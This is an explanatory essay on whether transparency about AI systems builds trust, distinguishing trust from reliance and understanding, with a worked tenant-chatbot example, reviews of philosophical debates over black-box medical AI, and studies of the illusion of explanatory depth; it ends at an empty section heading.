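# Whether transparency builds trust in AI systems, and how understanding an AI differs from trusting it

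## What transparency, trust and reliance mean

Transparency in artificial intelligence means making information about an AI system available. That information might be that someone used AI at all, how the developer built the system, why it gave a particular answer, or how certain that answer is. Designers, regulators and AI companies often argue for transparency by saying that people will trust a system more if they can see how it works. Testing that claim requires a clear definition of "trust", because people use the word both for what a user feels about a system and for what a user does with it.

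A tenant's landlord wants to keep part of her deposit to replace a worn carpet, and she asks a chatbot whether he may. The chatbot says no and gives these reasons: the carpet was eight years old, ordinary wear is the landlord's expense, and a deposit covers only damage. She now has to decide whether to refuse the deduction, and if the answer is wrong where she lives, she bears the consequences. The reasons may make her more confident in the answer, help her notice an error in it, or do neither. A researcher would need to measure her confidence and her ability to notice errors separately to find out which.

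### Kinds of transparency

An explanation is an account given to a user of why a system produced a particular output. Early AI programs were fairly easy to explain because they worked by logical inference on symbols that people could more or less read. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for proposals from the US military's research agency, recounts that the trace of those inference steps became the basis for explanation. Systems that learn from data work much better, but people cannot simply read their internal representations, so developers often produce explanations by separate means. One method is to treat the system as a black box, observe how its outputs change with its inputs, and fit a simpler model that roughly imitates it. For a loan decision, the result might be a short list of the factors that seemed to count most. Such a list can be plausible but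 unfaithful, meaning that it does not report what actually led the system to its output.

Many language models, the systems behind chatbots, write intermediate text before they answer, and the developer may show users this reasoning trace in full or as a summary. It looks like the inference trace of older programs, but that trace recorded the inference itself, while a language model's reasoning trace is more generated text, which can influence the answer without recording everything else that influenced it. Atf and Lewis (2025) warn in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* that these step-by-step accounts may not represent the real reasons for a prediction.

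The chatbot could also state its uncertainty, as a percentage or with a word like "probably", or cite sources, such as the local tenancy statute. Citations have the advantage that the tenant can check them without knowing anything about the chatbot.

Other information concerns the system as a whole. A developer can publish what data it used for training, how it tested the model and where the model did badly. The tenant might learn from this how often the chatbot gets housing questions right, but not whether its answer about the carpet is wrong. AI disclosure means telling others that AI helped produce a piece of work, and it can reach people who never used the system. If the tenant pastes the chatbot's paragraph into a letter, the disclosure would go to the landlord.

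In every case transparency describes what is available. The tenant may ignore the test report, or read the explanation and misunderstand it.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is an attitude of willingness to depend on a system when its output may be wrong and a mistake would harm the user. Reliance is acting on the output, whatever the user feels about it. The tenant has relied on the chatbot even if she refuses the deduction with serious misgivings, because the deadline is tonight and a solicitor would cost more than the carpet. Trustworthiness is whether the system and its makers deserve trust.

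The split between attitude and behaviour follows Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. They place it in a sequence that the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein proposed, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust guides reliance without fully determining it, because circumstances often prevent people from acting on their intentions. An operator may trust an automatic controller and mean to use it, yet have no time to engage it, or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. Reliance also depends on the operator's workload and confidence in their own skill.

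Not everyone draws the line in the same place. A much-cited definition by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman from 1995 makes trust a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention. *Trust Us*, a paper that compares the two definitions, connects them through risk: a person weighs the attitude against the perceived risk, and the intention is the result. On that model the tenant could think equally well of the chatbot in a dispute over £40 and in one over £4,000, and be willing to act on its answer only in the cheaper one. (Philosophers also disagree about whether anyone can trust a tool, as opposed to merely relying on it.)

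More trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. Lee and See compare people's trust in automation with what the automation can do, and call trust calibrated when the two match. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities and may lead people to misuse it, while distrust falls short of them and may lead people to reject a useful system. As an example of overtrust, they cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. They also describe distrust in some paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the controllers' potential benefits.

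People need more than trust that is calibrated on average. Lee and See also ask how specific a person's trust is, meaning whether it applies to the system as a whole or varies with the function in use and the current situation. Someone who knows that a chatbot is right four times in five has calibrated trust in it, but that knowledge won't help much with the next answer unless they also have some idea of where it tends to make errors.

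Lee and See group the information that supports trust into performance (what the automation does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). The kinds of transparency fit these categories reasonably well. Published test results inform a user about performance, an explanation or reasoning trace is meant to reveal process, and documents about a developer's aims bear on purpose. Lee and See also give a reason to expect explanations to raise trust. They hold that operators tend to trust automation if they can understand its algorithms and the algorithms seem capable of achieving the operators' goals. Because the algorithms need only seem capable, an unfaithful explanation could also raise trust.

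### How researchers measure trust and reliance

Researchers mostly measure trust by asking participants to rate the system, or their agreement with statements about it, on a numbered scale. Of the 90 studies that Atf and Lewis collected, 60 relied mainly on surveys and questionnaires and the other 30 on interviews and observation.

Researchers have to measure reliance by watching what people do. In the usual design, a participant answers a question alone, sees the system's advice, and then may revise the answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which used this design or a longer version of it. The design yields two simple measures. The agreement fraction is the share of decisions that match the system's advice. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the participant switched to the system's answer.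 Each measure appears in eight of the 22 studies. Neither accounts for whether the advice was right.

Researchers can measure reliance more precisely when they know the correct answers. Overreliance means following the system when it is wrong, underreliance means not following it when it is right, and appropriate reliance means avoiding both. Researchers have paid more attention to overreliance, which 13 of the 22 studies measured, than to underreliance, which eight measured.

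### One hundred answers and three users

Suppose Nadia, Tom and Ruth volunteer at a tenants' advice centre. Each asks the same chatbot the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and it gets 80 right. They can accept an answer, or reject it and give the opposite one. Nadia accepts every answer. Tom rejects half of them at random, on average 40 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Ruth looks into the answers that seem odd to her and rejects 20, of which 16 are wrong and four are right.

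| | Nadia (accepts all) | Tom (rejects half at random) | Ruth (rejects mostly wrong ones) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 80 | 80 | 40 | 76 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 20 | 10 | 4 |
| Agreement with the chatbot | 100% | 50% | 80% |
| Overreliance (share of wrong answers accepted) | 100% | 50% | 20% |
| Underreliance (share of right answers rejected) | 0% | 50% | 5% |
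| Accuracy of final decisions | 80% | 50% | 92% |

If asked how much they trust the chatbot on a scale from 1 to 7, all three might say 5. Nadia has noticed no errors but doesn't like to give top marks. Tom thinks the chatbot is decent and vaguely feels he should push back now and then. Ruth knows roughly how often it fails. A questionnaire would show no difference between them, although their final accuracy ranges from 50% to 92%. In their review of experiments, Raees and Papangelis also note that users can report high trust in a system without any objective sign that they rely on it appropriately.

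Tom overrelies half as much as Nadia but makes 30 fewer correct decisions. If a warning label made Nadia decide as Tom does, it would count as a success in any study that measured only overreliance, despite the lost correct decisions. The agreement fraction can mislead in a similar way. A volunteer who rejected 20 answers at random would agree with the chatbot exactly as often as Ruth does, but would on average reject 16 right answers along with four wrong ones and decide correctly 68% of the time.

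The arithmetic behind the table is short. With yes-or-no questions,

final accuracy = system's accuracy + errors caught − right answers thrown out.

Ruth starts with the chatbot's 80 correct answers, gains 16 by catching errors and loses four by rejecting good answers, which leaves her with 92. Checking adds less when the system is better. If the chatbot got 95 answers right, Ruth could catch at most five errors, and wrongly rejecting five good answers would cancel that gain. Each catch also adds less on open questions, because someone who spots a wrong answer still has to find the right one.

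Final decisions also don't show whether the chatbot changed anyone's mind. Ruth may have already known many of the answers, in which case her agreement with the chatbot isn't evidence of reliance. Ten of the 22 studies address this by using the answers people gave before they saw the advice, an approach that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of cases in which people switched to the advice when they were wrong at first and the advice was right. *Relative self-reliance* is the share in which people kept their answer when they were right at first and the advice was wrong. If Ruth began with the wrong answer on 25 of the questions that the chatbot got right, and switched on 21 of them, her relative AI reliance is 84%. If she began with the right answer on 18 of the questions that the chatbot got wrong, and kept it on 16, her relative self-reliance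 is 89%. Without the chatbot, she would have scored 73.

These measures mostly assume that a question has one correct answer and that the user either accepts or rejects the advice, so they suit some uses of AI better than others. A chatbot's draft letter can be sound in one paragraph and wrong in the next, and Raees and Papangelis found little work on how to measure reliance on such output. Most of the experiments they reviewed also recruited crowd workers, people doing small paid tasks online, who often had no expertise in the task and little to lose from a wrong answer. Such experiments fit poorly with a definition of trust that depends on the user bearing the consequences.

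### Where the assumption came from

Research on explanation surged with a programme that DARPA ran from 2017 to 2021. The agency's 2016 call sought machine-learning techniques that would let users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" the coming generation of AI systems. The intended users were people such as intelligence analysts, who have to decide whether to pursue recommendations from algorithms that sift large amounts of data. According to the call, the most accurate methods, such as deep learning, were often the hardest to explain.

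*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes a programme in which eleven teams built systems that could explain themselves and another studied the psychology of explanation. In the planned tests, people would do a task with explanations, with partial explanations, without explanations, and with a conventional system that offered none. The evaluators would then measure users' satisfaction with the explanations, their mental models of the system, their performance on the task, and whether they trusted the system appropriately. DARPA wanted appropriate trust rather than simply more trust, so an explanation that led a user to reject a bad recommendation would have served its aim. The programme's model of the process also included the possibility that explanations might produce inappropriate trust. But the agency assumed that users would need explanations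 to trust AI appropriately, and its call for proposals described explainable AI as "essential" for that purpose.

European policy documents made less cautious claims. The High-Level Expert Group on AI (AI HLEG), which drew up ethics guidelines for the EU, wrote in its draft of December 2018 that an ethical approach to AI "will generate user trust" and so help its uptake. This prediction covered the ethical approach as a whole, of which transparency is one part. The final version, which the European Commission published as *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), makes transparency one of seven requirements that a trustworthy system should meet. Under this requirement, people should know that they are dealing with an AI system, learn its capabilities and limitations, and get explanations of its decisions in a form that suits them. But whether a system deserves trust can differ from whether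 people trust it. A developer that published a poor test record would be meeting the transparency requirement, and might well lose users as a result.

In 2025 Atf and Lewis called the idea that explicability boosts trust a "commonly held assumption", though experiments had supported it only unevenly. They also borrowed Dwyer's earlier distinction between *trust enforcement*, which means presenting selected information to make people trust a system, and *trust empowerment*, which means giving people all the relevant information and letting them decide how much to trust it. If the tenant reads the chatbot's test record on housing law and decides to ring a solicitor instead, that is a failure of trust enforcement but a success for trust empowerment.

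## How understanding an AI differs from trusting it

Understanding an AI system means being able to explain how it gets from its inputs to its outputs and to predict what it will do in a new case, though people can feel they have these abilities when they don't. Trusting a system means being willing to depend on it. A person can understand a system and refuse to depend on it, or happily depend on it with no idea how it works. People who argue for transparency often see understanding as a step towards trust, because they expect a user who learns how a system works to become willing to depend on it. Since people sometimes trust things that don't deserve it, philosophers also ask when trust is warranted, meaning that the person has good reason to think the system will do what they need.

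### Four combinations

A structural engineer who drives across a bridge she designed both understands and trusts it. She can calculate how the arch carries the load, and that calculation is her reason for thinking the bridge will hold.

People can trust a system without understanding it, and understanding it may lead them to distrust it. A driver may trust a car's brakes until a mechanic finds the pads worn down to the metal. In 2015, Rich Caruana and colleagues reported that a model for predicting which pneumonia patients would die rated those with asthma as lower risk than the others. Hospitals had been sending patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care had kept them alive. A doctor who could see how the model treated asthma would be alarmed by the idea of using it to decide whom to send home.

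Medicines are the usual example of trust without understanding. Doctors prescribed aspirin to relieve pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism is still uncertain. Much like the patients who took those drugs, most people who use a chatbot rely on it without understanding how it works.

Evidence can support trust in something a person doesn't understand. Someone may not know how aspirin works but still trust it because it has been used and tested for decades. She wouldn't trust an unlabelled pill from a stranger at a festival, because she has no such evidence for it. Several philosophers have argued that evidence other than understanding can also support trust in AI.

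### The argument that trust does not require understanding

Patients and colleagues often expect an expert to explain a recommendation. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that this expectation suits structural engineering, where people know the relevant causes well, much better than it suits medicine. His argument has roughly five steps:

1. People have good reason to trust a recommendation if they have good evidence that following it works better than the alternatives.
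2. Careful testing can provide that evidence even when nobody can explain why the recommendation works.
3. Medical explanations are often wrong, so they are weaker evidence than tests.
4. Some opaque systems are more accurate than the doctors or simpler models that hospitals would otherwise use.
5. Doctors can therefore have good reason to trust an opaque system, and patients may suffer if hospitals insist on one that they can explain.

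London supports the third step with cases in which a plausible theory did harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed they were wrong. Many people also expected large doses of vitamins to prevent disease. Researchers tested beta-carotene in people at high risk of lung cancer, but had to stop the trial early because those who took it developed more cancer, and died more often, than those who did not. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although their developers usually had a theory of why they should work.

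London adds that doctors are opaque too. A doctor who adjusts a treatment for a patient's age and other illnesses draws on experience that she may not be able to put into words. The reason she gives afterwards may not be what led her to the decision. An AI system is at least easier to test than her intuition. He concludes that a blanket preference for simpler models is a "lethal prejudice" unless some other benefit to patients makes up for the lost accuracy.

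The asthma case looks like a counterexample because doctors caught the problem by seeing what the model had learned. London replies that the model correctly predicted who dies *given the care that hospitals normally provide*, which was the question its data could answer. The mistake would be using it to decide who needs care. He wants regulators to limit each system to the decisions on which developers have tested it, much as they approve a drug for particular conditions.

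This reply is sound but depends heavily on the testing. A test on more patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed the asthma prediction, because those with asthma would also have gone to intensive care. London also calls for trials that compare the system with usual care and measure what happens to patients. Such a trial could well have exposed the problem, but it might have harmed some patients with asthma, a risk that inspecting the model avoided.

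Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, reach a similar conclusion from the theory of knowledge. They begin with an objection to transparency. Suppose a black-box system classifies skin cancers from photographs, and a second program shows the doctor how a mole's size, shape and colour led to the classification. The doctor must then believe that the second program describes the first one correctly. If the second program is also opaque, she needs a third to check it, and so on. Eventually she has to accept a program on other grounds, which she could have done with the first one.

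The regress is a serious problem for explanations that come from a separate program, but much less so for a model that people can read directly, such as a risk score that adds two points for high blood pressure and three for age over 70. Durán and Jongsma suspect that restricting medicine to such models would defeat the purpose of using AI.

They offer *computational reliabilism* in place of transparency, a theory Durán had developed with Nico Formanek for computer simulations. It holds that people have good reason to believe a system's results if a reliable process produced them, meaning one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is dose-AI, an imaginary system that calculates chemotherapy doses. If dose-AI is reliable, medical staff have good reason to believe its dose is right, even though none of them can follow the calculation.

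The theory concerns the process rather than its results so far, because an unreliable process can get lucky. Suppose dose-AI is right 95% of the time, and another program picks at random from five doses. The second program will get three doses in a row right about once in 125 attempts. Its record will then match dose-AI's after three correct answers, but its chance of getting the fourth right is still 20%.

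Doctors therefore need evidence to tell the two programs apart. Durán and Jongsma list four sources, none of which involves following the system's internal steps. Developers can compare the system's answers with known solutions and experimental data, check whether the results reflect the disease or a quirk of the model, and look at how the system and others like it have performed in use. Experts in the field can also judge the results.

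They claim only that a system's reliability gives doctors good reason to *believe* its result, not that it settles what to do about it. Suppose a reliable system detects a raised risk of sepsis, a dangerous infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become infected. Both groups accept the prediction and want to keep the baby safe.

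### Where a track record runs out

Past success is good evidence of future success only while the conditions behind it last. *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust* calls trust based on performance alone naive, because it rests only on the assumption that the future will be like the past. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, give an example of how this assumption can fail. A system learns to judge how serious a patient's cancer is, partly from the patient's postcode. People in one postcode live near a toxic factory, so when a scan is ambiguous, the system rightly favours a severe diagnosis. Five years later the factory closes and the extra risk disappears, but the system keeps giving severe diagnoses to people from that postcode. Some of them have surgery for tumours that would never have harmed them.

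Doctors would struggle to notice the overtreatment, because a patient who has lost a harmless tumour looks just like one cured by surgery. Véliz and colleagues argue that only randomised trials would reveal it. They also think the comparison with aspirin is weaker than it looks, because aspirin always works the same way, whereas many algorithms change as they take in new data. People also decide how an algorithm works in the first place.

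A system with a good record in one place may also be less reliable in another. Durán and Jongsma themselves mention that Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, was not equally reliable at a New York cancer centre and a hospital in Copenhagen. A chatbot's record on housing questions could likewise become out of date when the law changes or the developer replaces the model behind it.

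In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma answer that their list of evidence was never meant to be complete. Developers could add other indicators, such as measures of the system's uncertainty, and trust can come in degrees that depend on the strength of the evidence. London wants hospitals to keep auditing a system after they adopt it. These are good answers, but an audit usually finds a problem only after it has harmed some patients. Someone who knew that the system used postcodes and heard that the factory had closed could have raised the alarm the same day. This is an advantage of understanding, though it depends on one person knowing both facts and connecting them.

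A record of accuracy also doesn't show whose values a system serves. Véliz and colleagues imagine a patient and a doctor whose black-box system recommends chemotherapy. The recommendation may reflect a judgement about how much pain a few more months of life are worth. If the patient and doctor can't see that judgement, they can't ask whether the patient shares it. Even a diagnosis may depend on a view of what counts as a healthy body.

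Durán and Jongsma discuss a similar patient, who cares more about avoiding suffering than about living longer but faces a system that ranks treatments by how far they extend life. They blame the lack of choice rather than the system's opacity. A better system would list several suitable treatments, with their risks, for the doctor and patient to choose from. This would help her if the list includes the option she would prefer. She also needs to know what the system ranks treatments by, but the developer could publish that, and she would not have to understand the calculation. So the objection about values is a stronger argument for disclosing a system's purpose than for explaining particular outputs.

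A more detailed record of an AI's answers can also reveal something about its values. If a chatbot gets 80 out of 100 housing questions right, a tenant would need a breakdown of the 20 errors to see whether they mostly favour landlords.

These objections show that somebody has to keep collecting recent, local and detailed evidence of reliability, but not that the person relying on the system must understand it. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviews the arguments on both sides and similarly concludes that the case against black boxes that act autonomously in medicine is compelling but does not extend to every medical system that lacks explanations.

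It is somewhat unclear how far Durán and Jongsma reject transparency. Their article says reliability does not require transparency but, as Véliz and colleagues noticed, it also calls transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability. Durán and Jongsma later described their theory as a genuine alternative to transparency that does not involve opening the algorithm. The most consistent reading is probably that looking inside a system can provide one piece of evidence among several about its reliability.

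### Why understanding does not guarantee trust

To understand an AI system is to learn how it behaves. If it behaves badly, or behaves well for a purpose the user doesn't share, a user who understands it has more reason to distrust it than one who doesn't. Understanding therefore cannot guarantee trust, and it should reduce trust when the system is bad.

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and colleagues argue that interpretable models, which are simple enough for people to follow directly, let users decide whether to trust them, and that the result may be distrust. This is close to the trust empowerment that Atf and Lewis describe. A developer who makes a model interpretable to win users over may therefore be disappointed.

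Rudin wants to keep black boxes out of high-stakes fields such as medicine. Much of her disagreement with London is about whether simpler models are less accurate. London's charge of lethal prejudice applies when they are. Rudin denies that this is usually the case, at least when the data consists of meaningful measurements in a table, such as age and blood pressure. If she is right about a particular task, a hospital can choose a model that its doctors can read without losing accuracy. Otherwise, it has to decide how many more missed diagnoses it would accept for the sake of readability.

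Users may understand a readable model without understanding the part of the world it describes. London cites a system that predicted which patients would return to hospital and that associated a *negative* cocaine test with a higher risk. A doctor can know exactly what weight the model gives the test without knowing why the association exists. Perhaps doctors mostly order the test for patients who already worry them. The doctor also can't tell from the weight whether the association will hold in her own hospital. London also worries that people who can read such associations will mistake them for causes and try to act on them.

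A person can understand that something is safe and still be unable to trust it. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* describes beginners at rock climbing who have read that modern ropes do not break in normal use. They believe this but still worry about the rope halfway up the wall. The climbing coach Arno Ilgner has them climb a little above their last anchor and jump off repeatedly, until falling becomes boring. They had good reasons to trust the rope before the first jump, but came to trust it only with practice. Similarly, twenty uneventful journeys in a driverless car might do more to build a nervous passenger's trust than a lecture on its sensors.

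### Whether full understanding would make trust unnecessary

Some writers think that knowledge reduces the need for trust, so a person who knew everything about a system would not need to trust it. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), the more evidence people have for their expectations, the less they need to trust. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, quotes the philosopher Onora O'Neill as saying that trust is redundant when the outcome is guaranteed.

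People need trust when they depend on something that might let them down. If they knew for certain what it would do, it couldn't let them down unexpectedly, and they would no longer need to trust it. If this is right, transparency taken far enough would replace trust instead of building it.

An engineer who helped build a language model might know its code by heart, but the code mostly describes a long series of multiplications and additions. What the model writes depends on billions of numbers that it acquired in training. She could print out any of these numbers, but working through the arithmetic by hand would take longer than a human lifetime. Durán and Jongsma describe this kind of opacity by imagining a complex algorithm halted partway through. Nobody could explain the state it was in, how it got there or what it would do next, because people can't hold enough in their heads and they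 calculate too slowly.

An engineer who has, by most standards, complete information about a model may still need to trust it. If she asks it whether her landlord may keep her deposit, she is hardly better able than any other tenant to tell whether the answer is right, so she has to decide whether to depend on it.

Knowing what an AI system will say is different from knowing whether it is right. A user can find out a model's answer by running it. But even if she could predict every word the model would ever write, and so knew in advance that it would say a landlord may not keep a deposit, she still wouldn't know whether that was legally correct.

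Knowledge removes the need for trust only if it is knowledge of whether the output is correct. For example, a tenant who knew enough law to be sure of a chatbot's answer would not need to trust the chatbot, but she would also have little reason to ask it. People mostly consult an AI when they lack that knowledge or the time to acquire it, so understanding the system better is unlikely to make trust in it unnecessary.

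The climbers' experience also complicates the idea that evidence leaves less room for trust. Each safe fall gives them more evidence that the rope will hold, and by the end they trust it completely. Depending on the rope now takes less of a leap of faith, but if trust means a settled willingness to depend on something, the evidence has increased their trust.

### Whether people can trust an AI or only rely on it

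Many philosophers would say that the climbers rely on the rope but don't trust it. The distinction between reliance and trust goes back to a 1986 article by Annette Baier. Nguyen illustrates it with a lecturer who leaves for class when her colleague walks past her door, as he does every day at five to twelve. If he doesn't appear one day, she may be late and disappointed, but he hasn't wronged her. If he had promised to knock and didn't, she could feel betrayed. Baier held that people trust only where betrayal is possible, so they can rely on objects but not trust them. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the common view that people rely on a chair not to collapse but don't trust the chair.

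Baier argued that people who trust someone expect goodwill from that person, and feel betrayed on learning that the person doesn't care about them. O'Neill objected that patients can trust a doctor purely for her professionalism. Later philosophers have mostly explained betrayal without goodwill, for instance as a broken commitment, but they have kept the idea that trust is an attitude towards someone who could betray us. Psychologists tend to define trust more loosely. Under Lee and See's definition of trust in automation, a pilot can trust an autopilot whether or not it could betray her.

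Ryan uses the stricter idea to argue that nobody can trust AI. He starts from three accounts of trust, which agree that someone who trusts has confidence in the other party, thinks it competent and is vulnerable to what it does. People can stand in all these relations to an AI system. The accounts differ over motive:

- On the *rational* account the motive doesn't matter, and trust is a prediction about what the other party will do.
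- On the *affective* account the other party must act out of goodwill and be moved by the fact that someone is counting on them.
- On the *normative* account the other party must be living up to an obligation, and others must be able to hold them responsible if they fail.

Ryan argues that AI fails the affective test of trust because it feels nothing and so cannot care that anyone is relying on it, and that it fails the normative test because nobody can hold it morally responsible. It passes the rational test, but he denies that the rational account describes trust. He borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal penalties. His employees can predict that he will treat them well, but if they know why, they will call him reliable and still not trust him.

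A critic could say that Ryan's argument begs the question. He rejects the rational account largely because it leaves out betrayal, but the two sides disagree about whether trust must involve the possibility of betrayal. His best reply is the example of the employer. Most people who hear it will agree that something is missing from the employees' attitude to him, and they don't need a theory of trust to see this.

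Ryan also worries that if people call an AI system trustworthy, its makers may find it easier to blame the system when something goes wrong. He thinks it would be absurd for a car manufacturer to disclaim responsibility for a crash by saying the car made its own decision. In his view, people can trust the company and rely on the car, and he wants the EU's experts to replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI". He confined his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and current language models do far more than that. His points about feeling and responsibility may well apply to them too, but that would need a separate argument.

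*Beyond the algorithm* describes an attempt by the philosophers Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp to find a middle position. They think a thing is trustworthy if it is strongly disposed to meet its obligations, and that an AI system gets obligations from its function. That function comes partly from what its designers intended and partly from what it has a history of doing successfully. On this view, a tumour detector *ought* to detect tumours, and it can be trustworthy without having goodwill. "Trustworthy" therefore means more than "reliable", because a system could be very reliable at something it was never supposed to do. Ryan could answer that an obligation means little if nobody can hold the system to it.

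Lewis and Marsh (2022), in *What is it like to trust a rock?*, suggest that much of the debate over whether people should trust AI, or even can, misses the point, because people are already deciding for themselves. They treat trust as a heuristic for making decisions and think researchers should help people use it well. Their account is functionalist, so it concerns what trust does for the person who trusts and does not depend on what happens inside the thing they trust.

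This view's strength is that it applies to the decision people face. A tenant who has to answer her landlord tonight gains nothing from learning that she relies on the chatbot rather than trusts it. She still has to decide how far to depend on it, and whether an explanation or a test record should change her mind. Ryan's strongest response would be that the choice of word affects whom she blames if the answer is wrong. But Lewis and Marsh are mainly interested in how people decide before they act, and Ryan in who should answer for the result, so someone could accept the functional account of trust and still hold the company responsible.

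Nguyen challenges the idea that objects cannot betray anyone. He thinks there is a second form of trust, besides the kind people have in one another, which is an attitude of not questioning something. Someone with this attitude is disposed to accept that the thing will do its job and to turn aside doubts about whether it will. A person crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground but tests it before each step, while on a pavement she trusts the ground and thinks about something else. After an earthquake, people rely on the ground as much as before, and some of them say that it has betrayed them.

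Nguyen attributes this reaction to how closely people integrate a thing into the way they think and act. Someone whose bookshelf collapses is annoyed, but she reacts much more sharply when her car's steering or her memory fails, because she had been treating it almost as a part of herself. People need this kind of trust to save effort, since nobody could get through a day while questioning their memory, their phone and the floor.

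Followers of Baier can reply that "betrayed by the ground" is a metaphor, since nobody thinks the ground owed them anything, and that anger at a failing memory isn't an accusation. Nguyen grants that objects are not open to moral criticism, but says that even if "betrayed" is a metaphor, people use it because they are describing something stronger than reliance. The disagreement is then partly about which attitudes count as trust. Ryan can accept that people stop questioning their phones and still deny that the phones are trustworthy in his sense.

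Nguyen's account of trust shows how general knowledge can fail to affect particular decisions. He imagines a researcher who studies how unreliable human memory is but never doubts her own memory of what she had for breakfast. In his sense, she trusts her memory despite what she knows about memory in general. Similarly, a chatbot user may know that chatbots invent facts, and tell her friends so, but still accept each answer without questioning it.

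He also warns that it is gullible to adopt the unquestioning attitude too readily towards new technology. His example is Google Search, which steers people's attention and which the company can change without their noticing. A user who trusts it in this way has let other people adjust part of how she thinks. On this view, a good explanation might work by interrupting trust. If a chatbot's reasons lead the tenant to look up whether her carpet really counts as eight years old, she stops trusting the answer while she checks, even if she accepts it afterwards.

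## Feeling that one understands an AI, and actually understanding it

The reasons a chatbot gives might prompt a tenant to check its answer, but they might also make her feel that she understands and has nothing to check. Researchers measure felt understanding, a user's sense of knowing how a system works, by asking people to rate their own understanding. To measure actual understanding, they ask people to explain the system or predict what it will do. The two measures can give very different results.

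### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to think they understand how things work in more detail than they do. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the *illusion of explanatory depth* in 2002. For example, most adults have used a zip for years and would say they know how it works, until someone asks what the slider does to the teeth.

*Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later paper on the illusion, describes Rozenblit and Keil's procedure. They first taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote a step-by-step explanation of how four of them work, tried a question that they could answer only if they understood the mechanism, read an expert's account, and rated their understanding again. Their ratings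 were lower after they tried to explain than before.

People overrated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Someone who can't name a country's capital usually notices at once. The finding has held up well. *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees* (Körner, Schütz and Petersen, 2024) found that people also overrated their understanding of devices, in three studies with 607 participants in total.

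Rozenblit and Keil suggested several causes. People who can name the parts of a thing may assume they know how the parts work together. It is also hard to tell when an explanation is complete, and most people rarely have to give one. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* adds that people may confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how it works. Someone who has learned to get a chatbot to write good letters could easily make this mistake.

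Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2022), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that people who explained one thing also lowered their ratings of how well they understood unrelated things. Trying to explain a zip may partly make people more modest in general, so a lower rating doesn't necessarily mean that someone has found a gap in her knowledge of zips. A test of her knowledge is better evidence of such a gap.

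AI can also affect how well people feel they understand the subject they ask about. In a conference poster, *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, Aslanov (2025) reports that using ChatGPT magnifies the illusion of understanding. After asking about the carpet, the tenant could overestimate how well she knows tenancy law, as well as how well she knows the chatbot.

### A test with loan predictions

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) adapted Rozenblit and Keil's procedure to explanations of AI. Participants imagined lending money through a website that predicted how likely each borrower was to miss a payment. The predictions came from a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees. This one had 100, too many for a person to follow together, although anyone can follow a single tree.

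The explanations used Shapley values, a method from game theory that divides credit among the members of a team. Here it divided the difference between a borrower's predicted risk and the average risk of 32% among the facts about that borrower. Having three or more dependants, for example, lowered one applicant's predicted risk by seven percentage points. Participants saw 16 applicants in a table, with red shading on facts that raised the risk and blue on facts that lowered it. They could call up more applicants or invent one and see the prediction.

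The researchers ran the study online with 107 crowd workers, and over video calls with 40 people whom a researcher supervised. Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at each stage:

| Average rating of own understanding | Online | Supervised |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions alone | 4.33 | not asked |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| After writing down how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
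| After trying to predict its output | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| After seeing how well they did | 3.64 | 3.73 |

The prediction test had eight questions. In six of them participants chose one of five risk ranges for an applicant, and in two they picked the riskiest or safest of three applicants. Someone who guessed would expect to get

6 × 1/5 + 2 × 1/3 ≈ 1.9

right. The online group averaged 2.66 and the supervised group 2.85. Their wrong answers were also closer to the truth than guesses would have been, so they had learned something. But a rating of 4 was supposed to mean that a person understood how much each fact mattered relative to the others, and people at about that level still failed to predict the model's output two times in three.

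Writing an explanation lowered ratings significantly only in the supervised group. That group spent about 11 minutes on the explanation, while the online group spent under seven. The online group stayed confident until they saw their scores, and people who use AI outside an experiment rarely get one.

People in the study overrated what they had learned. Because everyone explored the explanations before taking the test, the results do not show whether the explanations taught them more than the predictions alone would have.

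### Explanations written by a language model

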